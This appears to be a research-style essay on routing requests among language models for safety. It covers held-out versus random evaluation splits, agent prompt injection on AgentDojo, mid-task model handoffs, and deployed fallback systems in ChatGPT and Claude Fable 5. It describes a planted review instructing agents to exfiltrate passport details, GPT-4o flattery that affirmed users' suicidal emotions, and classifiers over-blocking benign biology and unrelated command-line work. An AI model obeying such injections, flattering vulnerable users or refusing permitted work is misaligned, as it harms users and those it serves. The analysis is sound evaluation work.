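The router loses to the hindsight baseline in every case, by 3.6 to 8.2 points, but beats the deployable baseline on average, by 0.7 points with two models and 3.1 with all 44. Both comparisons use the same router and requests.

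The zero in the last row also depends on hindsight. Bhatti and Vaddina chose this baseline separately for each of the five parts. In each part, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful replies, but no model did so across all 393 requests.

A companion experiment compared held-out categories with random splits of the same requests. The advantage of hindsight was 4.5 to 11.3 points with held-out categories and only 0.3 to 3.0 points with random splits. For pools of two, this is because the model that looked safer in training was the wrong choice in 21% of cases with held-out categories, and was then worse by 20 points on average. With random splits, it was the wrong choice in 6% of cases, and was then worse by 4 points on average.

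### The collapse to one model

The router has a modest average lead over the deployable baseline, but the median difference is zero at every pool size. In a second run with 150 pools of two models, the router chose the same model as the baseline for every request in 91.5% of tests. It did less harm than the baseline in 6.9% of tests, which account for its average lead.

Choosing a model for each request contributed almost nothing even to these wins, because tuning had set λ to zero in nearly every case. Always using the model with the lowest average predicted harm accounted for 98.2% of the router's average gain in pools of two models and all of it in larger pools. The test therefore mostly compares choosing a fixed model by predicted harm with choosing one by measured harm.

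With all 44 models, the router's harm rate was 7.7 points lower on average in the two tests where these choices differed and identical in the other three, which gives the overall lead:

2/5 × 7.7 = 3.1 points.

A result that depends on two choices of model is weak evidence for either method.

With predictions this weak on new categories, staying with one model is sensible, so the collapse that tuning produced isn't a fault in the training. The collapse does depend on the tuning rule, however. Bhatti and Vaddina used one λ for all pools of a given size. When they let λ vary from pool to pool, the router occasionally chose by request and did slightly less harm.

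### When the categories are familiar

On random splits, the same kind of router does choose by request, and it beats even the hindsight baseline by 1.5 to 3.6 points, depending on the size of the pool. With two models, it leads the hindsight baseline by 2.4 points. An operator would gain 2.7 points over the deployable baseline, or roughly two-fifths of the headroom. With new categories, the gain was 0.7 points, or 9% of a headroom of about 8 points.

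The same contrast appears among algorithms that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Petelin (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, used 24 classes of function, with 15 versions of each, and trained selectors to rank five of these algorithms. A selector's error is the share of algorithm pairs it puts in the wrong order.

| What the selector uses | Error when every class appears in training |
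|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | 0.50 |
| Each algorithm's average rank | 0.30 |
| Features designed to be uninformative | 0.13 |
| Standard features | 0.10 |
| The name of the class, and nothing else | 0.05 |

The second row is equivalent to a fixed model. The standard features beat it easily, but so did arbitrary statistics with no information about where on the function each value came from, and the name of the class beat them all. When Petelin held out whole classes, every selector except the random one did about as well as the average ranking.

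Petelin concludes that splits of the first kind are flawed and that some published results are probably unreliable. That is right if the aim is to find features that explain why an algorithm suits a problem. But an operator whose requests stay within known categories only needs to recognize the category. The versions within one of Petelin's classes are often shifted copies of a single function, though, so they are probably more alike than two requests about weapons.

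Real traffic will contain both familiar and new categories, and the operator has to choose λ before knowing the proportions. Tuning λ on random splits produces a router that switches models readily, even on unfamiliar requests. Tuning it on held-out categories produces one that rarely switches, so it gives up most of the 2.7 points available on familiar requests.

### How accurate the predictions must be

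It would be convenient to have a single AUROC above which a router wins. In Bhatti and Vaddina's experiments with artificial predictions, the break-even value depended on the baseline as well as on shrinkage:

| Models in the pool | Against the hindsight baseline | Against the deployable baseline | Against the deployable baseline, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
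| 5 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 44 | impossible | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first two columns are for a router at full strength (λ = 1), which needs between 0.68 and 0.79 against the deployable baseline. If the hindsight baseline has no harm, even a perfect predictor can only match it.

The requirement depends on the baseline, the pool size, the amount of shrinkage and how the errors are distributed. In pools of three models with the AUROC fixed at 0.80, a router did 1.0 point less harm than a hindsight baseline or 5.5 points more, depending only on how widely the scores were spread. It did more harm than the baseline when the scores of harmful cases were spread more widely than those of safe ones. The likely reason is that a wide spread gives a few harmful cases very low risk scores. These few cases have little effect on the AUROC, but a router that always takes the lowest score will select them.

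Bhatti and Vaddina found that the mistakes of a three-model router were concentrated on the hardest requests, which an AUROC averaged over all requests does not show. They grouped the requests by the share of the 44 models that failed on them. When the router switched away from the deployable baseline, the harm rate rose by 0.7 points on average where fewer than 15% of the models failed, and by 33 points where 50% to 70% failed.

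### How far the HELM result extends

Requests for copyrighted text, which make up 100 of the 393, have a large effect on the result. In pools of two, holding out categories raised the advantage of hindsight by 4.1 points, but by only 1.1 points without the copyright requests. With only seven categories, the result also depends on which of them share a test part. The study's own grouping gave a larger advantage than 89% of 200 random groupings, which averaged 3.7 points.

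The choice of judge matters most in the full pool:

| Who decides what is harmful | Advantage of hindsight, 44 models | Router's lead over the deployable baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Either judge | 11.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Llama judge alone | 9.2 points | 1.0 point |
| GPT judge alone | 1.2 points | none |

The results are steadier in pools of two models, where the advantage is 3.0 to 4.3 points and the lead is 0.6 to 0.9 points under every definition. The collapse to one model also happens with every judge.

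Bhatti and Vaddina then measured the advantage of hindsight on other safety benchmarks, using pairs of models. Their test, which they wrote down in advance, was whether the 95% confidence interval for the increase caused by holding out categories was entirely above zero.

| Benchmark | Random splits, per 1,000 requests | New categories, per 1,000 requests | Met the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, HarmBench requests | 2.6 | 45.4 | yes |
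| SORRY-Bench | 3.6 | 7.6 | yes |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.2 | 5.3 | yes |
| HarmBench, with attacks | 0.6 | 1.9 | no |
| HELM, XSTest | 2.2 | 4.4 | no |
| HELM, simple safety tests | 7.4 | 6.4 | no |
| XSTest, human verdicts | 0.5 | 0.3 | no |

Three of the seven benchmarks passed the first test, and the effect is large only on HELM's HarmBench requests. There is little to measure on the last three benchmarks because some of the models never gave a harmful reply. A second test, added later, compared each result with those from random regroupings of the same requests, and four benchmarks passed it. Two of the study's predictions failed. The advantage on AIR-Bench was about a quarter of the expected size, and the benchmarks where the safety ranking changed most between categories did not have the largest advantages. On LLMRouterBench, using the hindsight baseline made no difference in the full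 pool of 20 models.

Nobody can yet predict where hindsight will matter, which is a good reason to report both baselines every time. The table covers only the baselines. Bhatti and Vaddina ran routers only on the HELM requests and a set of tests for AI agents, so the finding that a tuned router ties with the deployable baseline rests on much less evidence than seven benchmarks would provide.

It can be unclear which fixed model is best. Lee scored 14 models in ten ways, varying the marking rule and looking at each language separately, and five different models came first at least once. Under the main rule, the winner led by one question out of 294. But when its two identical runs were marked separately, it got 249 questions right in one and 252 in the other. A router that beats the best model by one or two questions on such a test may therefore have done so by chance.

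### Eight small models and correct answers

The low recovery that Shihab and colleagues found for correct answers looks like this for each set of questions:

| Questions | Best fixed model | Oracle | Headroom | Best router's gain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (300, science) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (300, everyday events) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 points | 2.6 points | 9.3% |
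| GSM8K (200, mathematics) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 points | 1.5 points | 7.5% |
| MMLU (300, 57 subjects) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 points | 2.3 points | 7.6% |

Compared with the fixed models, the oracle answered about 245 more questions in total, and the best router given only the question answered 22 more.

Their baseline is demanding. They picked a separate fixed model for each set of questions, using data kept apart from the test, so a router could not beat it just by recognizing that a question was about mathematics. It had to distinguish between questions within a set. Much of a router's usual gain comes from recognizing the type of task, so low recovery is unsurprising here.

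The size of the gain is quite uncertain. The confidence intervals run from zero to 12.2 points on ARC-Challenge and from zero to 20.9 on GSM8K. There is stronger evidence that every policy in that analysis leaves room for improvement, at least 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 17.5 on MMLU.

Their counts also show that a router can do worse than the fixed model. Its gain is the number of questions it rescues, by choosing a right answer where the fixed model was wrong, minus the number it spoils, by choosing a wrong answer where the fixed model was right. One rule they tried asks every model and keeps the most confident answer. On GSM8K it rescued 16 questions and spoiled 39, which lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Selectors of problem solvers can make up for bad choices more easily. Lindauer and colleagues report that in the 2017 competition the oracle was on average 31.8 times as fast as the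 best fixed algorithm on the tables that recorded running time, so one good choice could save enough time to offset many slightly slow ones. When replies are simply safe or harmful, each spoiled request cancels one rescue.

### Why SCRouter's scores look so much higher

SCRouter's 72.0 for security requests seems hard to square with a recovery of 9%. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the scale, since Zhang and colleagues measure from random choice. Other studies can be put on roughly the same scale with

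score = 100 × (random choice's harm − router's harm) / (random choice's harm − oracle's harm),

or with wrong answers in place of harm. Shihab and colleagues give the necessary averages for their own test and for LLMRouterBench, and Bhatti and Vaddina give them for a full-strength router on new categories in HELM. The fixed models in the LLMRouterBench and HELM rows are hindsight choices.

| Test | Score of the best fixed model | Score of the router |
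|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues, 8 models | 49 | 54 |
| LLMRouterBench, 20 models | 45 | 54 |
| HELM, 2 models | 66 | 62 |
| HELM, 44 models | 90 | 75 |

The router in the first row recovered 9% of the headroom and scores 54. The router in the last row scores 75, higher than SCRouter's 72.0, even though it did harm on 8.4% of requests, against 3.3% for the best fixed model. The comparison with SCRouter is approximate because SCRouter's score is an average over a range of costs. But a router can score in the seventies on this scale and still do much worse than a single model.

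Zhang and colleagues report that the best fixed option was well below the oracle in every dimension of their benchmark, so there was room to improve on it. But their results table has no row for a fixed model, so it is unknown how much SCRouter improved on the best one.

Random choice from SCRouter's pool of 12 public models is also a weak baseline, because some of the models are very small and some of the output limits are very short. HELM's pool of 44 models includes one with a harm rate of 3.3%, so a router has little room to improve on it. A pool of mid-sized public models may not include a model that safe, and routing could help more there.

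The mixture of requests matters most for the overall score. Suppose half the requests are ordinary and half are dangerous, and an operator has two models with these invented rates of good replies:

| | Ordinary requests | Dangerous requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Cautious model | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| General model for ordinary requests, cautious model for dangerous ones | 80% | 90% | 85% |

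Either fixed model gets 65%, and so does choosing at random. If the oracle gets 95%, the rule in the last row recovers two-thirds of the gap, although it treats all dangerous requests alike. Bhatti and Vaddina's 393 requests are all dangerous, so this gain isn't possible in their test. In a real service, an operator could get it with a classifier and two fixed models.

The studies agree more on requests from new sources. SCRouter's security score fell to 47.3 on these requests, and several older routers did no better than choosing a model at random, which any reasonably safe fixed model should beat.

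### What a common test would have to report

Bhatti and Vaddina looked for published evaluations of safety routing that they could score again with both baselines, and found none that had released results for individual requests. They ask researchers to do four things:

1. State which groups of requests were held out of training.
2. Choose the fixed model on training data and then leave it alone.
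3. Report the hindsight baseline separately, as a reference point.
4. Publish the result for every request, with the groups, so that others can redo the comparison.

To settle the disagreement with SCRouter, a test would also need to report harm rates on the same requests for random choice, both fixed baselines, the router and the oracle, so that readers could convert between scales. It would need both random splits and held-out categories, because an operator's traffic lies somewhere between the two. It should report each judge's verdicts separately, and refusals of harmless requests alongside the harm rates.

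If a router can choose short outputs and cheap models, the test should compare it at each budget with the best single combination of model and output limit that the budget allows. The test should also include the rule that uses one fixed model for ordinary requests and another for dangerous ones, because that is the cheapest alternative an operator could build. The researchers should report how often the router used a different model from the deployable baseline. If it almost never did, a lead over that baseline comes from a better choice of fixed model.

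Zhang and colleagues could add the fixed baselines without running any model again, because SCRouterBench already includes a score for every request with each of the 144 combinations of model and output limit.

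## Agents and long conversations

Most of the tests so far end with a single reply. But many services now use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser and reading the results. Ordinary conversations also run over many turns. A router that chooses a model only at the start must do so before most of the relevant evidence exists.

### An instruction that arrives after the choice

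Suppose a user asks an agent to compare reviews of three hotels and book the best one:

1. The router reads the request, finds nothing dangerous in it and picks model A.
2. Model A opens the hotels' web pages.
3. One review contains a sentence that an attacker wrote for AI agents, telling them to send the user's passport details to a certain address.
4. Model A either ignores the sentence or obeys it.

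This kind of attack is called a prompt injection. The harm depends on step 4, but the router had already chosen a model at step 1. The user's request would have been the same without the attacker's sentence, so no analysis of the request's text could reveal the attack.

A router can still learn which kinds of request are exposed to such attacks. Suppose 1% of booking requests lead to a page like this one, where A obeys the attacker 40% of the time and B 5%. The router can at best predict from the request that every booking carries a risk of 0.4% with A and 0.05% with B. It can send all bookings to B, but it can't use A for just the 99% that meet no attack, even if A is better at booking hotels.

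### What a perfect advance choice is worth

AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out tasks, and some of the data they read contains planted instructions. Bhatti and Vaddina used it to calculate the most that a choice made in advance could achieve. They took complete runs by different configurations, each a model with or without a defense, and let an oracle pick the safest run for each scenario. The oracle's harm rate was at most 1.05 percentage points below that of the hindsight baseline. In a pool of five configurations, it was 1.8 points below that of the deployable baseline (0.5% versus 2.3%).

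These gains are small because there was little harm to prevent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 28 configurations, did harm in one of the 478 scenarios that all 28 completed, and the next best did harm in five. The timing problem does not explain the small gains, because the oracle selects using the outcome of every run.

The router that Bhatti and Vaddina trained used predictions with an AUROC of 0.884 on 949 scenarios from one family of attacks, far above the 0.651 for word counts on HELM. Tuning still set λ to zero in all five tests, and the router always used the same configuration as the deployable baseline.

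AgentDojo shows that routing is unnecessary when one model is nearly perfect, but it can't show what happens when every model has serious but different weaknesses. When Bhatti and Vaddina removed the safest configurations, a router beat the deployable baseline in most tests, though it completed fewer of the users' tasks. They don't count this as evidence for routing, because they chose which configurations to remove using the harm measured on the same data. They call the lack of a suitable benchmark the main gap in their evidence.

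### Pairs of model and defense

Adding a defense to a vulnerable model reduced harm much more than routing could. On one family of attacks, GPT-4o did harm in 47.7% of scenarios without a defense and in 6.8% with the strongest one, a reduction of 41 points. Routing could gain one or two points, but it started from a model that was already very safe, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Replacing GPT-4o with the safest configuration would have prevented even more harm than adding the defense.

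Bhatti and Vaddina conclude that a pool should contain pairs of model and defense, because a defense can help one model more than another. These invented harm rates illustrate the problem:

| | No defense | With a filter on tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48% | 7% |
| Model B | 15% | 12% |

An operator who tests only the undefended models will choose B and end up with 12% after adding the filter, when testing all four pairs would have led them to choose A with the filter, at 7%.

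Pairs also reduce the timing problem. The router still chooses at the start, but its choice can include a filter that checks every tool result and acts when an injection arrives, even though the router could not have predicted the attack.

The outcome table grows quickly because each combination of model and defense needs its own column. Five models, each run with one of four defenses or with none, need 25 columns. Some of these columns will be nearly redundant. For example, of the five configurations in AgentDojo's pool, the two safest are the same model with and without a defensive prompt.

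As with single models, every pair has to be tested on the same attacks. The defended GPT-4o runs covered only one family of attacks, while the undefended runs covered fifteen. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared them without allowing for this difference, one defense appeared to raise harm to 41.7%, but every defense lowered harm when the attacks matched.

### Choosing again at each turn

A router that chooses again during a task can use the record of the work so far, including any injected text. Bhatti and Vaddina tested how well this record predicts harm in AgentDojo runs, measuring AUROC separately for each model:

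| What the predictor reads | New tasks | New tasks and new kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The run before the injection is visible | 0.722 | 0.705 |
| The run up to the step with the injection | 0.808 | 0.703 |

Giving the predictor the injected text improved its predictions when similar attacks had appeared in training, but made no measurable difference on new kinds of attack. Pooling all the models would have given a misleading result. In the pooled data, adding the agent's first message to the predictor's input raised the AUROC from 0.500 to 0.803, because the message revealed which model wrote it and the models' harm rates ranged from 1.1% to 56.3%. This doesn't help a router, since it has already chosen the model.

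Another possible signal is whether the model itself mentions a suspicious instruction, although an attacker can influence this. Bhatti and Vaddina used logged runs from a different set of attacks to simulate a system that hands the task to a fallback model whenever the current model does not mention a suspicious instruction. Two of the models never mentioned an attack and a third did so in 2 of 420 runs, so the fallback received 94% to 98% of tasks. The system was about as safe as the fallback model.

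In conversations, the new evidence is often what a message refers to. "How much would be too much?" is a different request after a discussion of coffee than after a discussion of sleeping pills. MultiTurnRoute, which Xue and colleagues published in November 2026, is a platform for routers that choose at every turn. Its own router, Chain-of-Route, keeps one vector for the last two exchanges and another for the conversation as a whole. A learned gate, α, then decides how much of this history to use:

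predicted quality = f(message, α × history).

The gate averaged 0.78 on messages that depended on earlier turns and 0.28 on the others. The team counted a message as dependent if removing the earlier turns lowered the answer's score by at least 3 points on a 10-point scale. By that definition, 58.7% of the test messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, were dependent.

Chain-of-Route also allows for the discount on text that a model has recently processed, or cached. It estimates the cost of a turn as

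input price × length of conversation − discount × cached tokens + output price × length of reply.

Suppose a conversation has reached 20,000 tokens. If the current model costs $3 per million tokens, or $0.30 per million cached tokens, processing the cached conversation again costs $0.006. Switching to a model that costs $1 per million tokens raises that to $0.02, because the new model has nothing cached.

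Xue and colleagues tested the router Chain-of-Route on a pool of five Qwen3 models. They measured the lowest cost at which each router matched the strongest model's quality, on a scale where 1 is the highest cost in the pool. Chain-of-Route needed 0.59 on WildChat, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier router, and 0.65 compared with 0.78 on a second dataset. In conversations of eight or more turns, it needed 0.45, while a router that read only the latest message needed 0.92.

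MultiTurnRoute used an automated judge to score the quality of each answer, and it reports no safety results, such as rates of harm or over-refusal. An operator could train the same design on harm verdicts, but would need to set the cost term carefully. That term penalizes switching more heavily as the conversation grows, so it could keep the router from switching to a safer model when a user works up to a dangerous request through harmless steps.

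### Taking over half-finished work

A model that takes over mid-task inherits the previous model's reasoning and mistakes. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured the effect using 500 real software problems. They paired a cheap model with a strong one from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol) and switched between them at seven points during the work. The new model always kept the edited files, and it received either the full history, a summary or no history.

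The table shows what percentage of the quality gap between the two models each handoff closed. 0% means no better than the cheap model alone, and 100% means as good as the strong one.

| Handoff | Claude, full history | Claude, no history | GPT, full history | GPT, no history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to strong | 47% | 64% | 36% | 84% |
| Strong to cheap | 50% | 28% | 79% | 53% |

A strong model that took over with the full history recovered less than half of the gap. For Claude, this cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for using Opus from the start and $0.90 for discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus. Removing the history helped the strong models and hurt the cheap ones, which seem to benefit from a better model's reasoning.

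These results come from coding tasks and may not hold for safety. If a router switches models because it detects a possible prompt injection, removing the history also removes the attacker's text, though the new model could read it again by reopening the same page. A summary by the first model could pass on the attacker's instruction. Either way, the new model can't undo some of the first model's actions, such as sending an email.

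### Why old logs misjudge a switch

The cheapest way to test switching models mid-task is to replay logs. An evaluator with complete runs by models A and B can estimate the result of switching from A to B by looking up how B did on the same task. But B's logged run started from the beginning and never passed through the situation A would have left it in. After a real switch, B may open different pages and never encounter the prompt injection in the log, or encounter a different one.

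Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured the error by making real switches. The experiment stopped coding agents 30% or 70% of the way through a run, rebuilt their working environment and let either the same model or a different one continue. This table shows the average share of the remaining steps that still matched the original log up to the first difference:

| Models and time of the break | Same model continues | Other model takes over |
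|---|---|---|
| Small to large, early | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large, late | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small, early | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small, late | 86% | 39% |

After an early switch, at least 92% of what a replay would score never happened. Even without a switch, the small model's output often differed from its own log, although its settings were supposed to make it produce the same output every time.

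Gonuguntla also used logs to predict whether each switched run would solve its task. The predictions were right at least 96% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. In five cases, either the prediction or the real run was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. This was a small pilot with two weak models that solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. It is therefore better evidence that runs diverge than that replay would rank routers wrongly.

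Conversations have the same problem, because a user's next question depends on the last answer. MultiTurnRoute offers a replay test on 3,996 recorded conversations, in which the user's messages stay the same whatever the router does, and a live test in which a simulated user responds to each answer. A replay could easily hide the safety effect an evaluator is looking for, because its errors on AgentDojo could be as large as the effect itself, one or two points. Bhatti and Vaddina found no published test of switching models mid-task during an attack.

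### When the stakes change during a session

Commercial routers already have to decide how much of a session to consider. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) announced a router for customers who reach AI models through the company's network. A classifier scores each request's complexity, and the router balances expected quality against cost. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that the classifier also scores ambiguity, dependence on context and stakes. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

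InfoQ adds that practitioners have questioned how information about the stakes is carried through a long agent session. Suppose a user begins by mentioning that a database holds live customer records, then asks the agent to find duplicates and list the oldest ones. Twenty steps later, the user writes "Delete them." This message is the shortest and clearest of the session, and the only one whose effects may be permanent. A classifier that reads only this message cannot determine what "them" refers to or whether the records are live.

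Difficulty can change in the same way. In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, Eisele (2026) imagines a program that creates duplicate orders after a timeout. Finding the setting that controls retries may be easy, but it leads to a harder question in the same session.

Other products handle this in opposite ways. LiteLLM's *Autorouter v2* has an option that keeps the first turn's model for the whole session. This avoids handoffs but brings back the timing problem, because a hostile user could open with a harmless question and keep the model chosen for it. TrueFoundry classifies every turn as simple, medium or complex and lets a conversation move up to a stronger model but never back down, so it can move up at most twice. A similar rule could keep a conversation with a cautious model once it has turned dangerous. But TrueFoundry's levels measure difficulty rather than danger, so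 a dangerous instruction like "Delete them" could be classified as simple.

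## Safety routing in deployed products

ChatGPT and Claude already route some requests by danger instead of difficulty. According to their makers, both services use a simpler method than a learned selector. A program checks whether a message belongs to a sensitive category and, if so, the message goes to a model the company chose in advance.

### ChatGPT and emotional conversations

OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router may switch to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such topics with extra care. It selects a model separately for each message, and the switch is temporary. Turley said the goal was to keep answers in line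 with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

The news site The Decoder connects the router with GPT-4o, an older model. In spring 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed some users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company first presented emotion-based routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", but Turley said it applied to anything sensitive or emotional.

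Users identified one model that ChatGPT switched to as "gpt-5-chat-safety" and found signs of another for messages that might be asking for something illegal. One user's tests showed that harmless personal messages often went to the stricter model too, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Critics called this patronizing and objected that ChatGPT revealed the switch only to people who asked which model was active. The tests are good evidence that false alarms happened, but they don't measure how often.

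OpenAI also changed the default model itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version with an update from October 3, which the company developed with more than 170 mental health experts. Automated graders judged the replies:

| Subject of the test | Unsafe replies, August | Unsafe replies, October |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 72.7% | 7.4% |
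| Unhealthy emotional dependence | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Intent to self-harm | 12.6% | 6.7% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases its models handled badly, so the rates are not typical of ordinary use. But they show how improving one model can reduce the value of routing. In the first row, switching away from the default could have prevented at most 73 unsafe replies per hundred in August and 7 in October. However, these figures are for GPT-5 Instant, while the reactions Turley was answering concerned GPT-4o. The addendum gives no results for the router, so it is unclear how much harm the switching prevented.

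### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The same underlying model is available with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted organizations. In the launch announcement, Anthropic describes classifiers that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 writes the reply instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

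Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, gets these requests because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic did not choose it for better behavior, since Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 showed similarly low levels of misaligned behavior in the company's tests, which includes deceiving users and cooperating with misuse.

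The fallback also depends on how a customer reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the web, desktop and mobile apps switch models automatically. For developers who connect their own software, the request is blocked and they receive a category for the refusal, unless they have turned on automatic fallback or written their own fallback.

Anthropic found that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but it ran that test with blocking instead of fallback. With fallback, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so users of the apps still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give.

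### Harmless requests that fall back

A fallback rate includes both dangerous and harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers are wrong. Suppose 5% of sessions fall back and one session in a thousand has a malicious user. Even if the classifiers catch every malicious user, 49 of every 50 fallbacks affect someone who meant no harm. Anthropic does not count all of these as false positives. Its classifiers flag requests based on their content, so they are working as intended when they flag an honest virologist's question about a covered topic.

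The rate also depends heavily on what people ask. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report on independent tests of Fable 5, cites results from two testing companies. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic accepted these errors deliberately. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because the alternative was a delay of weeks or months, and because a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi similarly argues that without the fallback, people would have had Opus for everything, not an unrestricted Fable. That is a good argument for someone who sees a fallback once a month, but Fable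 5 adds little to Opus for a biologist whose requests nearly all fall back.

The safeguards have changed several times since. In June a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

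In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should catch, then retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly stay with Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests but didn't report how many it misses, which is needed to judge whether the change made the service less safe.

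By then the destination was Opus 5, because Anthropic's rule is to use its latest Opus model. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less capable than Fable 5 in biology. The protection depends on that difference, so Anthropic has to check it again with every new Opus model.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. In its system card, Anthropic explains that the model's greater skill at cyberattacks called for a wider safety margin. The model's classifiers cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that in Anthropic's own published results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

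The November release still has two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards in the Fable version. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This lets Anthropic consider who is asking and why, which no router could find in the text of a request.

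### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that took effect without notifying the user. It covered requests for work on building the most advanced language models, such as systems for training them across many computers. Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Fable 5 answered these requests itself, with its abilities deliberately reduced, instead of falling back to Opus. The first version of the system card estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic.

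Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, according to thezvi. Under the change listed in the system card for June 11, these requests trigger a fallback to an Opus model, as the others do. Users now see a notice in the apps.

The hidden version affected a tiny share of traffic, but unlike with visible fallback, an engineer who got a poor answer could not tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake. The engineer therefore had no reason to try another model or report a false positive. Anyone testing Fable 5 on such work would have recorded the reduced ability as the model's own.

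### Why the weaker model may be the right destination

Unlike a learned selector, the rule in these products does not estimate how the destination model will respond. It therefore sends that model a dangerous request even if the model handles that kind of request badly.

Sending dangerous requests to a less capable model can still make sense, because harmful replies differ in severity. These invented figures are for 1,000 dangerous requests about biology:

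| | Capable model | Less capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 10 | 30 |
| Average severity of each | 50 | 1 |
| Total harm | 500 | 30 |

A router trained on outcomes labeled only "safe" or "harmful" would prefer the more capable model, because it causes harm a third as often as the less capable one. However, the less capable model is far safer when harms are weighted by severity. A selector could learn this from outcomes scored by severity, but nobody can collect many examples of a model helping to make a biological weapon. A rule that covers the whole subject doesn't require such examples.

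The first row of the table may also matter in practice. paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The classifiers send that model the most suspicious requests, so this doesn't prove that it is easier to break. To find out, Anthropic would have to give both models the same flagged requests, with the classifiers switched off, and compare how often and how badly each failed.

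### The vLLM Semantic Router

An operator who wants to build something similar can start from free software. The vLLM Semantic Router belongs to an open-source project for running language models. As Red Hat's *Intelligent inference request routing for large language models* (2025) describes it, the router chooses like this:

1. A small text encoder turns the request into a vector, and the router compares it with vectors for different kinds of task.
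2. If one category matches with enough confidence (0.6 in the sample settings), the router looks up each model's score for that category and picks the highest.
3. If no category matches well enough, the request goes to a default model.

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with 14 categories, and each model has the same score for every request in a category. This is the lookup by task type that Lee tested, with a classifier supplying the type. The scores measure correct answers, so this isn't a safety router. An operator could turn it into a very simple learned safety selector by replacing the scores with each model's harm rate in each category.

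The router does have one safety feature, for personal data. A second classifier looks for items such as names, card numbers and addresses, and each model has a list of the types it may receive. The router considers only models whose lists allow every type found in the request. In Red Hat's sample settings, none of the three models may receive card numbers, so a request containing one is refused.

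A fixed rule suits this kind of harm better than a prediction would. Sending private data to an outside company does the damage, however good the reply is, so the operator has to prevent it before any model runs. The rule still depends on the classifier, and a card number that the classifier misses still gets sent.

### Where cost-saving routers send dangerous requests

Routers built to save money can also affect safety by accident, as RouteLLM's handling of sensitive topics showed. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, presented at the 2026 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL), tested three open routers and two commercial ones from Amazon's Bedrock service. Each chooses between a stronger and a weaker model. The researchers gave them harmful requests from a public collection called AdvBench, such as requests for help with hacking or violence:

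| Router | Stronger and weaker model | Sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Open, matrix factorization | GPT-4o, Mistral-7B | 4% |
| Open, BERT text classifier | GPT-4o, Mistral-7B | 8% |
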